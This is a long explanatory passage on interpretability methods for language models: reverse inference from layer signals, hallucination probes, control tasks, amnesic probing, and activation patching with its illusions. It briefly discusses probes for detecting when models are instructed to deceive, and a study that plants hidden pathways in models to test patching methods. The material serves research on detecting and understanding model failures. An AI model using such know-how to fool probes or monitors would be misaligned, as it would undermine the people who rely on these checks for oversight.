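Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, argues that researchers use reverse inference for two different purposes. In a predictive reverse inference, activity only has to indicate that a process is taking place, as haemoglobin A1C in the blood indicates diabetes. In a functional one, the activity has to help carry out the process. He thinks decoding works well for prediction but often cannot support claims about function.

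A decoder uses any difference that helps it tell tasks apart. If two tasks require different button presses, it can distinguish them by activity in the motor cortex, even if the researcher wants to study memory. In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf (2021) mentions a study that decoded reinforcement (reward and punishment) from 30 percent of all voxels, spread over nearly every major part of the brain. Few people would conclude that the function of all these voxels is to process reinforcement.

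Decoder weights can also mislead, because a decoder can give a large weight to a region that contains no information about the task. Suppose region A contains a useful signal plus noise from the scanner, and region B contains only the same noise. The best decoder subtracts B from A to remove the noise, so the two regions get weights of equal magnitude. In another example that Weiskopf describes, the uninformative region gets twice the weight of the informative one. The same could happen in a hallucination detector that combines all the layers of a language model.

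Weights may also be unstable. In one study, settings that gave about 72 percent accuracy produced weight maps that did not correlate between repetitions. More reproducible maps came with lower accuracy, and when the correlation reached 0.5, accuracy had fallen to chance. *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* (Varoquaux and Thirion, 2014) presents decoding as a principled approach to reverse inference, but also notes that its accuracy tests the model as a whole, not the contribution of each variable.

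Decoding can be ambiguous in the same way as the older method. Knops and colleagues trained a decoder to tell left from right eye movements using activity in part of the parietal lobe, and it was correct about 70 percent of the time. They then applied it to people doing arithmetic, treating "right" as addition and "left" as subtraction. It correctly classified 61 percent of additions and 49 percent of subtractions, or about 55 percent overall. Activity in this region could therefore indicate an eye movement, a step in addition, or something that both require.

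Weiskopf still recommends that neuroscientists use decoding to find regions worth investigating by other methods. His argument applies to the claim that a hallucination originates in a layer, because that claim is about what the layer does, but it is not an objection to hallucination detectors.

### From a layer signal to a wrong answer

A brain region can be relatively quiet during a task, but every layer of a standard transformer processes every token. Layer 3 is therefore active for every answer, so knowing that it was active provides no evidence about any particular answer. Only a specific pattern in the layer, such as unusually uneven attention to "not", can provide evidence.

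Suppose a model answers 1,000 difficult questions and gets 800 wrong. A signal in layer 3 appears in 90 percent of the wrong answers and 85 percent of the right ones, which makes 720 wrong answers and 170 right ones:

*P(wrong | signal) = 720 / (720 + 170) = 0.81*

Seeing the signal raises the probability of an error from 80 to 81 percent. A paper could truthfully report that the signal appears in 90 percent of hallucinations, or that 81 percent of the answers with the signal were wrong. Both figures sound impressive, but the first omits how often the signal appears in right answers, and the second omits that 80 percent of all answers were wrong.

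A significance test would not reveal the problem. With these numbers, the difference between 90 and 85 percent has a p-value of about 0.04. With 10,000 answers and the same percentages, the p-value would be far below one in a million, but the signal would still raise the probability of error to only 81 percent.

The result depends on how often the signal appears in right answers, and on how often the model is wrong to begin with:

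| Signal in wrong answers | Signal in right answers | Bayes factor | P(wrong) if 80% are wrong | P(wrong) if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 81% | 5% |
| 90% | 45% | 2 | 89% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 97% | 32% |
| 30% | 1% | 30 | 99% | 61% |

The signal in the last row misses most errors but provides the strongest evidence when it appears. The table also shows why a detector may perform worse than expected outside the benchmark researchers developed it on. A signal with a Bayes factor of 9 is nearly conclusive when most answers are wrong, but if only 5 percent are wrong, about two-thirds of the answers it flags are correct.

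### From a wrong answer to a named process

A signal that appeared in every wrong answer and no right one would not show why the answers were wrong. In *SYMLoc*, Lamba and colleagues interpret uneven attention as a breakdown in symbolic processing, but the same unevenness could accompany a missing fact, an unfamiliar name or a long prompt.

In the example above, suppose the model mishandled "not" in 200 of the 800 wrong answers and relied on a false stored fact in the other 600. The signal appears in 192 of the negation errors (96 percent) and 528 of the factual errors (88 percent). Among the 720 wrong answers with the signal, 27 percent are negation errors, compared with 25 percent of all wrong answers. Among all 890 answers with the signal, 22 percent are negation errors, compared with 20 percent of all answers. Someone who diagnoses a negation error whenever the signal appears will be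 wrong almost four times out of five.

Finding the signal in 96 percent of negation errors would be consistent with the theory that the model mishandles negation, but the rival theory that it stored a false fact predicts the signal almost as well. In *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?*, Coltheart (2013) calls it the "consistency fallacy" to present data as support for a theory merely because they are consistent with it.

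### Labels such as "early layers do syntax"

Researchers often describe a model's early layers as handling word forms and grammar and its later layers as handling meaning. These labels usually summarise forward inferences, such as finding that a probe recovers grammatical information best from certain layers. A researcher who sees an unusual signal in those layers and concludes that the model made a grammatical error is making a reverse inference. That inference works only if the signal is rare when the model handles grammar correctly.

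Results from 2025 and 2026 give little reason to assume this. In the tests by Méloux and colleagues, the layers labelled "grammar" changed with the baseline. Their geography test and Aiersilan's entropy measurements also found quite different kinds of information in layers near the input, so an unusual signal in an early layer could relate to grammar, geography or the format of the prompt.

The overlapping circuits in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* are also evidence against exclusive labels. But these studies used different models and measurements, and none counted how often a particular signal appears across many tasks, as Poldrack did for Broca's area. Their results therefore cannot provide a Bayes factor for any label.

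Smaller units may be more selective. A whole layer resembles Poldrack's 40-millimetre cube, while a single attention head or a direction in the activations is closer to his 4-millimetre one. However, searching many heads requires a stricter correction for multiple tests.

### Data for a strong inference

To connect a layer signal with mishandled negation, a researcher needs separate evidence of which answers involved that error. The model's behaviour can provide it. If the model gives the wrong answer to "Which of these countries is not a member of the Arctic Council?", the researcher can ask about each country separately, without the word "not". If the model answers these questions correctly, it has the facts and probably failed on the negation. If it gets them wrong, a false or missing fact is the likelier cause. Some errors will fit neither description and need their own group.

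Neuroscientists have combined behaviour with brain scans in a similar way. Greene and colleagues inferred from brain activity that some moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save several others, engage emotion. People also took longer to approve of such acts than to reject them, but the pattern reversed for less personal dilemmas. The researchers interpreted the delay as a sign of emotional conflict. Poldrack thinks this behavioural evidence strengthens the inference, provided the interpretation of the delay is plausible.

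Once the answers are sorted, the researcher can count how often the signal appears in each group. The table compares the signal from the earlier example with an imaginary one that is much more selective:

| Group | Answers | With the earlier signal | With a selective signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, mishandled "not" | 200 | 192 | 120 |
| Wrong, false stored fact | 600 | 528 | 18 |
| Right | 200 | 170 | 4 |
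| Share of answers with the signal that mishandled "not" | | 22% | 85% |

The selective signal is absent from 80 of the 200 negation errors but rarely appears in the other groups. Its presence would therefore support a confident diagnosis of a negation error. It wouldn't yet show where the error began, because the signal may reflect a mistake in an earlier layer or information that the model doesn't use.

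The comparison groups need to be large, because a signal that seems absent may only be rare. If the signal appears in none of 100 answers with a false stored fact, its true rate could still be about 3 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence limit. If it also appears in 60 percent of negation errors, the Bayes factor favoring a negation error over a false stored fact could be as low as 20. With only 20 answers in the comparison group, the true rate could be about 14 percent and the Bayes factor only about 4. The groups should also include questions of the same length and format, and correct answers to questions with "not", to check that the signal doesn't just indicate the presence of a negation.

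The researcher should then test the signal on kinds of questions that were not used to choose it, as Varoquaux and colleagues did by holding out whole studies. The researcher should also recalculate the posterior for the conditions in which people will use the model. Suppose that in everyday use only 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, 10 because of negation and 40 because of false facts. If the selective signal appears at the same rates as before, it will flag about six negation errors, one factual error and 19 right answers. The share of flagged answers that mishandled "not" falls from 85 to 23 percent, although neither the model nor the signal has changed.

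## Information that is present in a layer but not used

A layer signal can be selective for one kind of error without helping to cause it, because later layers may not use the signal. Decoding in neuroscience has the same limit, and some researchers have tested whether the brain uses the information they can decode from it.

In *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour* (2018), Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson tested this with pictures of objects. They used scans from two experiments, each with 15 people who looked at the pictures while doing an unrelated task. For every voxel, they trained a classifier on a small cluster of surrounding voxels to tell animate objects, such as animals and faces, from inanimate ones, such as plants and tools.

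They then asked 50 other people online to sort the same pictures as fast as they could. A classifier draws a boundary between the activity patterns of two categories, and the patterns for some pictures fall close to it. If the brain uses the same patterns to decide, people should sort those pictures more slowly. The researchers correlated each picture's distance from the boundary with its typical reaction time, again around every voxel.

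In the first experiment, the classifier could decode the category at 11,745 voxels, but distance predicted reaction times for animate objects at only 6,410. In the second, the numbers were 8,824 and 2,015. Some prefrontal areas contained decodable information with no detectable link to behaviour. The gap was wider for faces and bodies. The classifier could tell them apart at 10,661 voxels, but distance predicted reaction times for faces at only 226 and for bodies at none.

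A missing correlation doesn't prove that the brain ignores the information. Distance did not predict reaction times for inanimate objects in any part of the brain, yet people can classify a hammer as inanimate. They may look for signs of life and answer "inanimate" when they find none, or the brain may combine patterns from larger areas than the classifier did. A correlation doesn't prove use either, since colourful objects might be easier both to decode and to recognise. *Decoding the Brain*, a philosophical critique of these methods, describes such correlations as relatively weak evidence.

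### Training and checking a probe

To train a probe on a language model, a researcher runs many texts through the model and records the activation vector *h* at one layer for each. The researcher also labels each text with the property of interest, such as whether the model's answer was right. A linear probe computes:

*score = w · h + b*

The probe then converts the score into a probability. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probabilities fit the labels, without changing the language model. The researcher tests the probe on new texts and repeats the process at every layer. Some probes are small neural networks that can detect more complicated patterns, but a flexible probe may succeed by learning the task itself.

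Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, every word had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Knowledge of grammar is useless for this, so the probe has to memorise which word has which tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

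*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The small network's success on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

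Control tasks also rest on a weak assumption, that activations contain no information about the random tags. Activations do identify words, and each word determines its tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after one of its probes predicted random tags well, although other tests had suggested that the probe added little of its own.

Researchers now adapt the control to the specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising an activation's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in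 the main analysis outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Properties the task does not need

Suppose the residual stream contained only two numbers, *x* and *y*, and every later layer used only *x*. A probe could recover *y* perfectly, but changing *y* would not change the output. Real residual streams contain thousands of numbers, and the same can happen with any direction that later layers don't use.

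Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that networks can carry information they do not use. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present tense in new sentences. On the simplest network, the probe was 82.2 percent accurate, compared with 82.4 percent when the network was trained on mixed tenses and 50 percent for guessing.

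Much of this information came from word vectors taken from an earlier model. When the word vectors started out random, accuracy fell to about 61 percent with either kind of training data. In a second experiment, the networks judged whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings as noise. A probe could still detect the "c" much better than chance, though less well in smaller networks.

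These networks were simpler than transformers, but unused information can easily remain readable for many layers in a transformer's residual stream too.

### Removing a property to see whether the model needs it

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT's activations and checked whether it could still predict words. They trained a linear probe, deleted the direction it relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did much better than always guessing the most common label. Deleting a single direction *w* from a vector *h* works like this:

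*h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] × w*

If *h* is (3, 4) and *w* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The first number is gone and the second is unchanged. As a control, the researchers deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows results for BERT's final layer:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
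| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Removing part-of-speech information clearly hurt its predictions. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random did nearly as much damage. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance to BERT's predictions, although six is a small sample for measuring a correlation.

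In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, slightly more than removing random directions did. Whether a model uses a property can therefore depend on the task.

Elazar and colleagues also removed part-of-speech information from each layer separately. When the word was hidden, part of speech was easiest to decode in the last layers, but removing it did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. When the word was visible, a probe could decode part of speech well at every layer, but removing it did the most harm at layer 11. A researcher who looked only for the peak in probe accuracy would have missed layer 3.

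Later layers often recovered some of the removed information, partly because the method removes only what a linear probe can detect. Deleting a single direction is an even weaker test, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that such a deletion cannot establish whether a model needs a property.

### Probes for hallucination and deception

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that a linear probe could read the truth perfectly from the activations of models that give false answers. The researchers then added the probe's direction to the activations at the point where the model chose its answer. The behaviour they were trying to change occurred about 20 percent of the time before the intervention and 21 to 23 percent after it, even when they made the added direction eight times stronger.

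Other decoded directions do affect behaviour, such as the one that Lee and colleagues removed from Qwen. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found both kinds in Qwen3-1.7B. Before the model had written anything, one probe predicted whether it would decline to answer or make something up. The probe worked best at the last of the 28 layers. When Kazei pushed the activations towards refusal, the share of previously wrong answers that opened like a refusal rose from 10 to 97 percent. Only 30 percent became actual refusals, because the model often wrote an opening such as "As of 2024" and then answered anyway.

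Nearly all of Qwen's refusals begin with a variant of the word "as", and the refusal direction mainly promoted those variants. The probe had found the first word the model was about to write, and the decision to refuse may have come from much earlier layers. Kazei also pushed along a direction that distinguished right from wrong answers. Few answers changed, and pushing either way changed about as many. This is weak evidence about other models, because Qwen's activations contained little information about correctness.

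A deception probe may also detect something other than deception. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) builds on experiments by Long and colleagues, who instructed models to respond to factual statements truthfully, deceptively or neutrally. A linear probe could predict the model's answer under all three instructions, most accurately near layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. Since the probe also works when the model is told to answer truthfully, the layer where it is most accurate isn't necessarily where deception begins.

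A probe's accuracy can even be the same at every layer. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the model Chameleon-7B was 100 percent accurate at all 32 layers, while interventions had their largest effect at layer 5.

Low probe accuracy is just as hard to interpret. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that a probe for detecting falsehoods in Minerva-7B was most accurate, at 0.77, about a third of the way through the model, and only about 0.61 accurate in layers 19 to 29. In those layers, the linear probe found traces of the true answer in 14 of 29 errors, but a different readout, the Jacobian lens, found them in 25.

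### Why an error can be predictable before it happens

Suppose a model answers 500 questions about famous people, 80 percent of them correctly, and 500 about obscure people, 20 percent correctly. A probe that detects only whether a name is famous will predict whether the answer is right with 80 percent accuracy. It might do so at layer 1, where a rare name already differs from a common one, even if nothing goes wrong until layer 14, where the model fails to retrieve the fact.

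Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question alone can predict an error. They gave only the questions to a separate model with 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on its output to predict which questions Llama-3-8B would get wrong. The AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 across six datasets. The classifier could use the question's subject, since Llama was weaker in some subjects, or its format, since yes-or-no questions are easier to guess.

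On one of these datasets, ParaRel, the small model scored 0.826 and a probe on Llama's own activations scored 0.888. When the test questions came from subjects absent from training, the small model fell to 0.576 and the probe to 0.703. The probe's lead doubled, so Llama's activations contained information that the small model lacked.

Seo and colleagues treat this lead as a measure of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. The measure is only approximate because AUROC scores aren't additive. The method also subtracts too much if Llama's internal estimate of whether it can answer correctly depends on how rare the name is.

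Kazei compared probes with four classifiers that used features of the question, such as its wording, length, subject and expected difficulty. On Kazei's own questions, the probe on Qwen3-1.7B beat the best of these classifiers by only 2.4 percentage points, and on obscure facts it did 2.5 points worse. For the obscure facts, nearly every layer was within the margin of error of the best one, so the peak was not meaningful. On PopQA, a public set of questions, the probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the best question-based classifier by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen. The problem is therefore much more serious in some models than in others.

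A probe may also detect low confidence. Seo and colleagues asked Llama to answer in one word and used only the probabilities of its most likely first tokens to detect errors. On ParaRel questions from new subjects, this method had an AUROC of 0.731, slightly better than the probe that used all 4,096 numbers in the activation vector. But low confidence may result from a missing fact, so the layer where it appears is not necessarily where the problem began.

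### Comparing right and wrong answers to matched questions

The simplest control is to compare right and wrong answers to questions of the same type, on the same subject and about equally famous people. The probe in the example above would fail this test because it makes the same prediction for all 500 famous names. Researchers can also match the answers for confidence, but they can never be sure they have thought of every relevant difference.

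Comparing different wordings of the same question removes more of these differences. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when someone rephrases the question from errors that persist in every wording. The first kind provides pairs with the same fact and the same name but one right answer and one wrong one. If the probe rates the wrong version as more suspicious in 130 of 200 such pairs, it is correct 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and fame or subject cannot explain the difference. The wording could still explain it, so each style of wording should produce right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others.

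When a model answers the same prompt several times, random sampling sometimes produces both right and wrong answers. Comparing these answers eliminates differences between prompts, but all activations up to the end of the prompt are then identical, so no probe on the prompt can tell the two outcomes apart. Differences can appear only after the model has written different tokens. If the wrong answer began with a randomly sampled token, it makes little sense to look for its origin in an earlier layer.

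Both methods leave out errors that the model makes every time, which may have different causes. A researcher can study these by asking the model about each underlying fact separately, as in the Arctic Council example. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) did this with questions that required a choice between two candidates. For about 61 percent of the errors made by one version of Claude, the model answered separate questions about both underlying facts correctly. If a probe could read those facts while the model was making the wrong choice, the researcher would have good reason to look for a failure to use them.

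### Five principles for inferring a mechanism

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu and colleagues set out five principles for getting from observations like these to a mechanism. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which a model names Sydney as Australia's capital:

| Principle | Question in the Sydney example |
|---|---|
| 1. Treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis | Is layer 14 the right unit, or one attention head within it? |
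| 2. Separate represented from used information | A probe reads "Sydney" at layer 14, but do later layers use it? |
| 3. Separate causal relevance from causal role | Does layer 14 store the false fact or only move it to the final token? |
| 4. Separate roles from organisation | Does layer 16 act as a backup for layer 14? |
| 5. Look for what stays the same | Does the explanation hold for other prompts and after retraining? |

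The third and fourth principles concern more than whether a model uses information. Hu and colleagues illustrate the fourth with an experiment on mice that had to wait before moving. During the wait, both halves of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced this activity in one half, it quickly recovered, but when they silenced it in both, it had not recovered by the end of the wait. Apparently, either half could maintain the activity and restore it in the other, which an experiment on only one half would not have revealed.

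Hu and colleagues don't prescribe an order for the principles or set thresholds, and they accept that a single study may address only some of them. For the second principle, they suggest removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected. They don't specify how thoroughly to remove it, how large the change should be or what to compare it with.

They warn, as a preliminary principle, that every inference depends on how researchers measure, but researchers can't tell from this warning which measurement to trust. If one researcher hid the word BERT has to predict and another left it visible, they could both follow all this advice and still disagree about whether part of speech matters most near layer 3 or at layer 11.

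## What activation patching shows about a layer

Activation patching can test whether a model uses the information in a layer. The basic experiment takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". The researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome".
3. In the patched run, it reads the Colosseum sentence again, but the researcher replaces some of its activations with the saved ones.

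If the model now answers "Paris", the copied activations were enough to change the answer. Often the answer moves only part of the way, so researchers calculate how much of the difference the patch recovered:

*recovered share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)*

Each term measures how strongly the model prefers the clean answer. A common measure is the logit difference, which here is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". If this difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the recovered share is 6/8, or 0.75. Repeating the patched run for every layer produces a layer profile.

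### What the researcher copies

Copying the whole residual stream at every token restores the clean answer at any depth, because later layers take only the stream as input. If the stream after layer 14 matches the clean run at every token, layer 15 and every later layer compute exactly what they computed in the clean run. The recovered share is 1 whether the researcher copies the stream after layer 2, 14 or 30, so the profile is flat and doesn't show where the failure begins.

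Copying the stream at only some tokens shows when information has left them. The two sentences differ only in the landmark, so at first the activations differ only at the landmark's tokens. After the last layer, only the final token matters, because the model predicts the next word from there. A model with 32 layers might give these recovered shares:

| Stream copied after layer | At the landmark | At the final token |
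|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 24 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 32 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

By layer 24, nearly all the information the answer requires from the landmark has reached the final token. This doesn't show that layers 17 to 24 retrieved the city, because an earlier layer may have written "Paris" into the stream at the landmark, and these layers may only have moved it.

To test a layer's own contribution, researchers copy only the output of its MLP or of one attention head. Even if this succeeds, the layer may not have produced the result alone. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize".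 In the corrupted run, random words replace both words. Copying the neuron's clean output restores "Prize", because that output already reflects the information the head copied. Copying only the head's output fails, because "Peace" is still missing.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. In the same circuit, patching either the head or the neuron this way breaks the answer. Restoring an answer shows which activations are sufficient for it, while breaking it shows which are necessary, so the two directions can identify different layers. When two components back each other up, restoring either one restores the answer, but corrupting only one has little effect.

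Path patching is even more precise than ordinary activation patching because the copied activation reaches only one chosen component, rather than everything after it. If layers 10 and 20 both affect the answer, path patching can show whether layer 10 acts only through layer 20, or acts directly while layer 20 amplifies its signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

### Causal tracing of facts

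Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, made patching famous by using it to look for where a model stores facts. They took 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" (Seattle). For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens instead of using a second sentence. The noise lowered the average probability of the right word from 27 percent to about 8.5 percent.

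They then restored the clean stream at one token and one layer at a time, a procedure they called causal tracing. As expected, restoring the final token worked in the last layers. They also found a strong effect much earlier, at the last token of the subject. Restoring the stream there at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 points, a recovered share of 47 percent.

The stream at layer 15 contains everything the model has added at that token so far, so this peak does not single out layer 15. Restoring the output of one MLP at a time generally had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring MLPs together. The best group, centred on layer 17, recovered 6.6 points, while groups of attention outputs at the same token recovered at most 1.6.

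In another test, Meng and colleagues restored the stream at a layer but kept the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring higher layers still had most of its effect. This is good evidence that the MLPs in the middle layers matter as a group. The researchers conjectured that any of these MLPs could store any fact equally well, and did not claim that any single layer is special.

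The averages also hide exceptions. In a prompt about the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", not at the end of the name.

These experiments provide little evidence about where hallucinations begin. The model completed all 1,000 facts correctly until the researchers damaged its input. But when a model names Sydney as Australia's capital, it makes the error without any noise added to the word "Australia". Meng and colleagues also edited facts in the middle layers, but whether tracing finds the best layer to edit is a separate question.

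### How the corruption and the score change the peak

The peak depends partly on how researchers corrupt the input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) repeated the tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. With random noise, Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, the peak nearly disappeared. Across settings, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacement did. In some arithmetic tasks, however, replacement gave the sharper peak. They do not conclude that the noise results are wrong.

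Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways that ordinary text does not. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found attention heads in the model that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. On normal sentences, these heads gave the right name an average attention of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, the heads worked as before with the roles reversed. When they added noise, the heads divided their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

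Restoring several layers at once also exaggerates the peak. Zhang and Nanda followed Meng and colleagues in corrupting the input with noise and measuring the effect in probabilities. They compared the effect of patching a group of neighbouring MLPs together with the sum of the effects of patching each one separately. The peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high when the MLPs were patched together. The layers in a group may do something together that none does alone, so the result describes the whole group rather than the layer at its centre.

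The choice of score matters as well. Suppose each of six successive layers raises the logit difference by 2, taking it from −6 to 6. If only two answers are possible, the probability of the right one rises like this:

*0.2% → 1.8% → 12% → 50% → 88% → 98.2% → 99.8%*

The third and fourth layers seem to add 38 percentage points each, and the first and last less than 2, although all six contribute equally. Probabilities can also hide components that work against the right answer. If the right answer's probability is already 3 percent in the corrupted run, a harmful component can lower it by at most 3 points. Zhang and Nanda missed one such attention head when they used probabilities but detected it with the logit difference.

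Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference also has a weakness. In the corrupted run, the model scores the wrong answer well above the right one. A patch that damages the model can remove that gap without adding any information about the right answer. In the Eiffel Tower example, moving the logit difference from −4 to 0 would count as a recovered share of 0.5, even if the model assigned equally low probabilities to "Paris" and "Rome". Researchers should therefore also check whether the score of the right answer has risen.

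### How a patch can create its own pathway

A layer's activations contain many kinds of information, so researchers often patch a single direction within them. They can use an optimisation method such as distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction that changes the answer as intended when patched. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching such a direction can have this effect even if the model otherwise never uses it.

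Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. It has three internal numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. It copies the input to *a* and *c*, always sets *b* to 0, and computes:

*output = 2b + c*

Only *c* passes the input to the output, because the output does not depend on *a*, and *b* never changes. If the input is 3, the internal numbers (*a*, *b*, *c*) are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. Suppose a researcher patches in activations from a run with input 5, but only along the direction that raises *a* and *b* equally. The sum of *a* and *b* is 5 in the new run and 3 in the old one, so the patch adds 1 to each. The internal numbers become (4, 1, 3) and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5.

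The patch used the variation in *a*, which has no effect on the output, to switch on *b*, which is normally silent. This produced exactly the output the researcher would expect if this direction carried the input, even though it does not.

Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing sentences with the right name. They measured how far a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, where 100 percent means that the preference disappeared:

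| Patch at the last token of layer 8 | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| One direction inside the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% |
| The whole MLP | −8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP seemed important, but patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. In the residual stream, all three patches gave consistent results. Makelov and colleagues consider the stream less prone to this illusion because everything the model adds at a token passes through it, while information can bypass an MLP.

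An optimiser has many opportunities to find misleading directions because at least three-quarters of the dimensions in this MLP's hidden activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, much as the salmon study found apparent brain activity in a dead fish. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that related causal methods can produce explanations for random networks.

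One objection is that the labels in the simple network are arbitrary. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that describing the same network with rotated axes could make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal, but they reply that in a real transformer this would require mixing the activations of different components. Wu and colleagues have also disputed how often such illusions arise in practice.

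### States the model would not reach by itself

A patch combines activations from two runs, and the model may never produce that combination on its own. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with natural activations that all lie within a circle of radius 1, including the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They also found that three common kinds of intervention, including DAS, moved real models' activations away from their natural range.

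Moving activations outside their natural range is harmless for many purposes if the difference does not affect later layers, but it is a serious problem if it activates a pathway that is silent in normal use. Grant and colleagues built a small network with such a pathway. Shifting the activations of a class B example by the average difference between the classes made the network classify it as A, but only by activating a unit that had been silent for every natural example. When they moved the patched activations back into the natural range, the classification no longer changed. They recommend that researchers report how far their interventions move activations from the natural range and test the interventions in several contexts.

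In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so did not affect normal behaviour. The researchers could switch them off to see which successful patches depended on them. In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". For the three kinds of pathway that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 percent of the successful DAS patches relied mainly on the planted pathways.

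In the pronoun task, two common measures of how far a patch moves the activations did worse than guessing at identifying successes that came from a planted pathway. These patches were often closer to the natural range than genuine ones. Liu and Chen identified them better by forcing later neurons back into their normal range and measuring how much of the model's preference disappeared.

The researchers also ran this check on the original models. Among successful patches that copied a whole activation vector at one token, none depended on neurons outside their normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of successful patches depended on such neurons when the researchers barred DAS from the most informative directions in a grammar task. Copying whole vectors therefore looks safer than searching for a direction with DAS, but the results do not prove that it is safe, because the check can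 miss unusual combinations of neurons. It caught 80 to 94 percent of the planted cases in which single neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6 percent of those in which only the combination was unusual.

### Patching, deletion and the logit lens in an audio model

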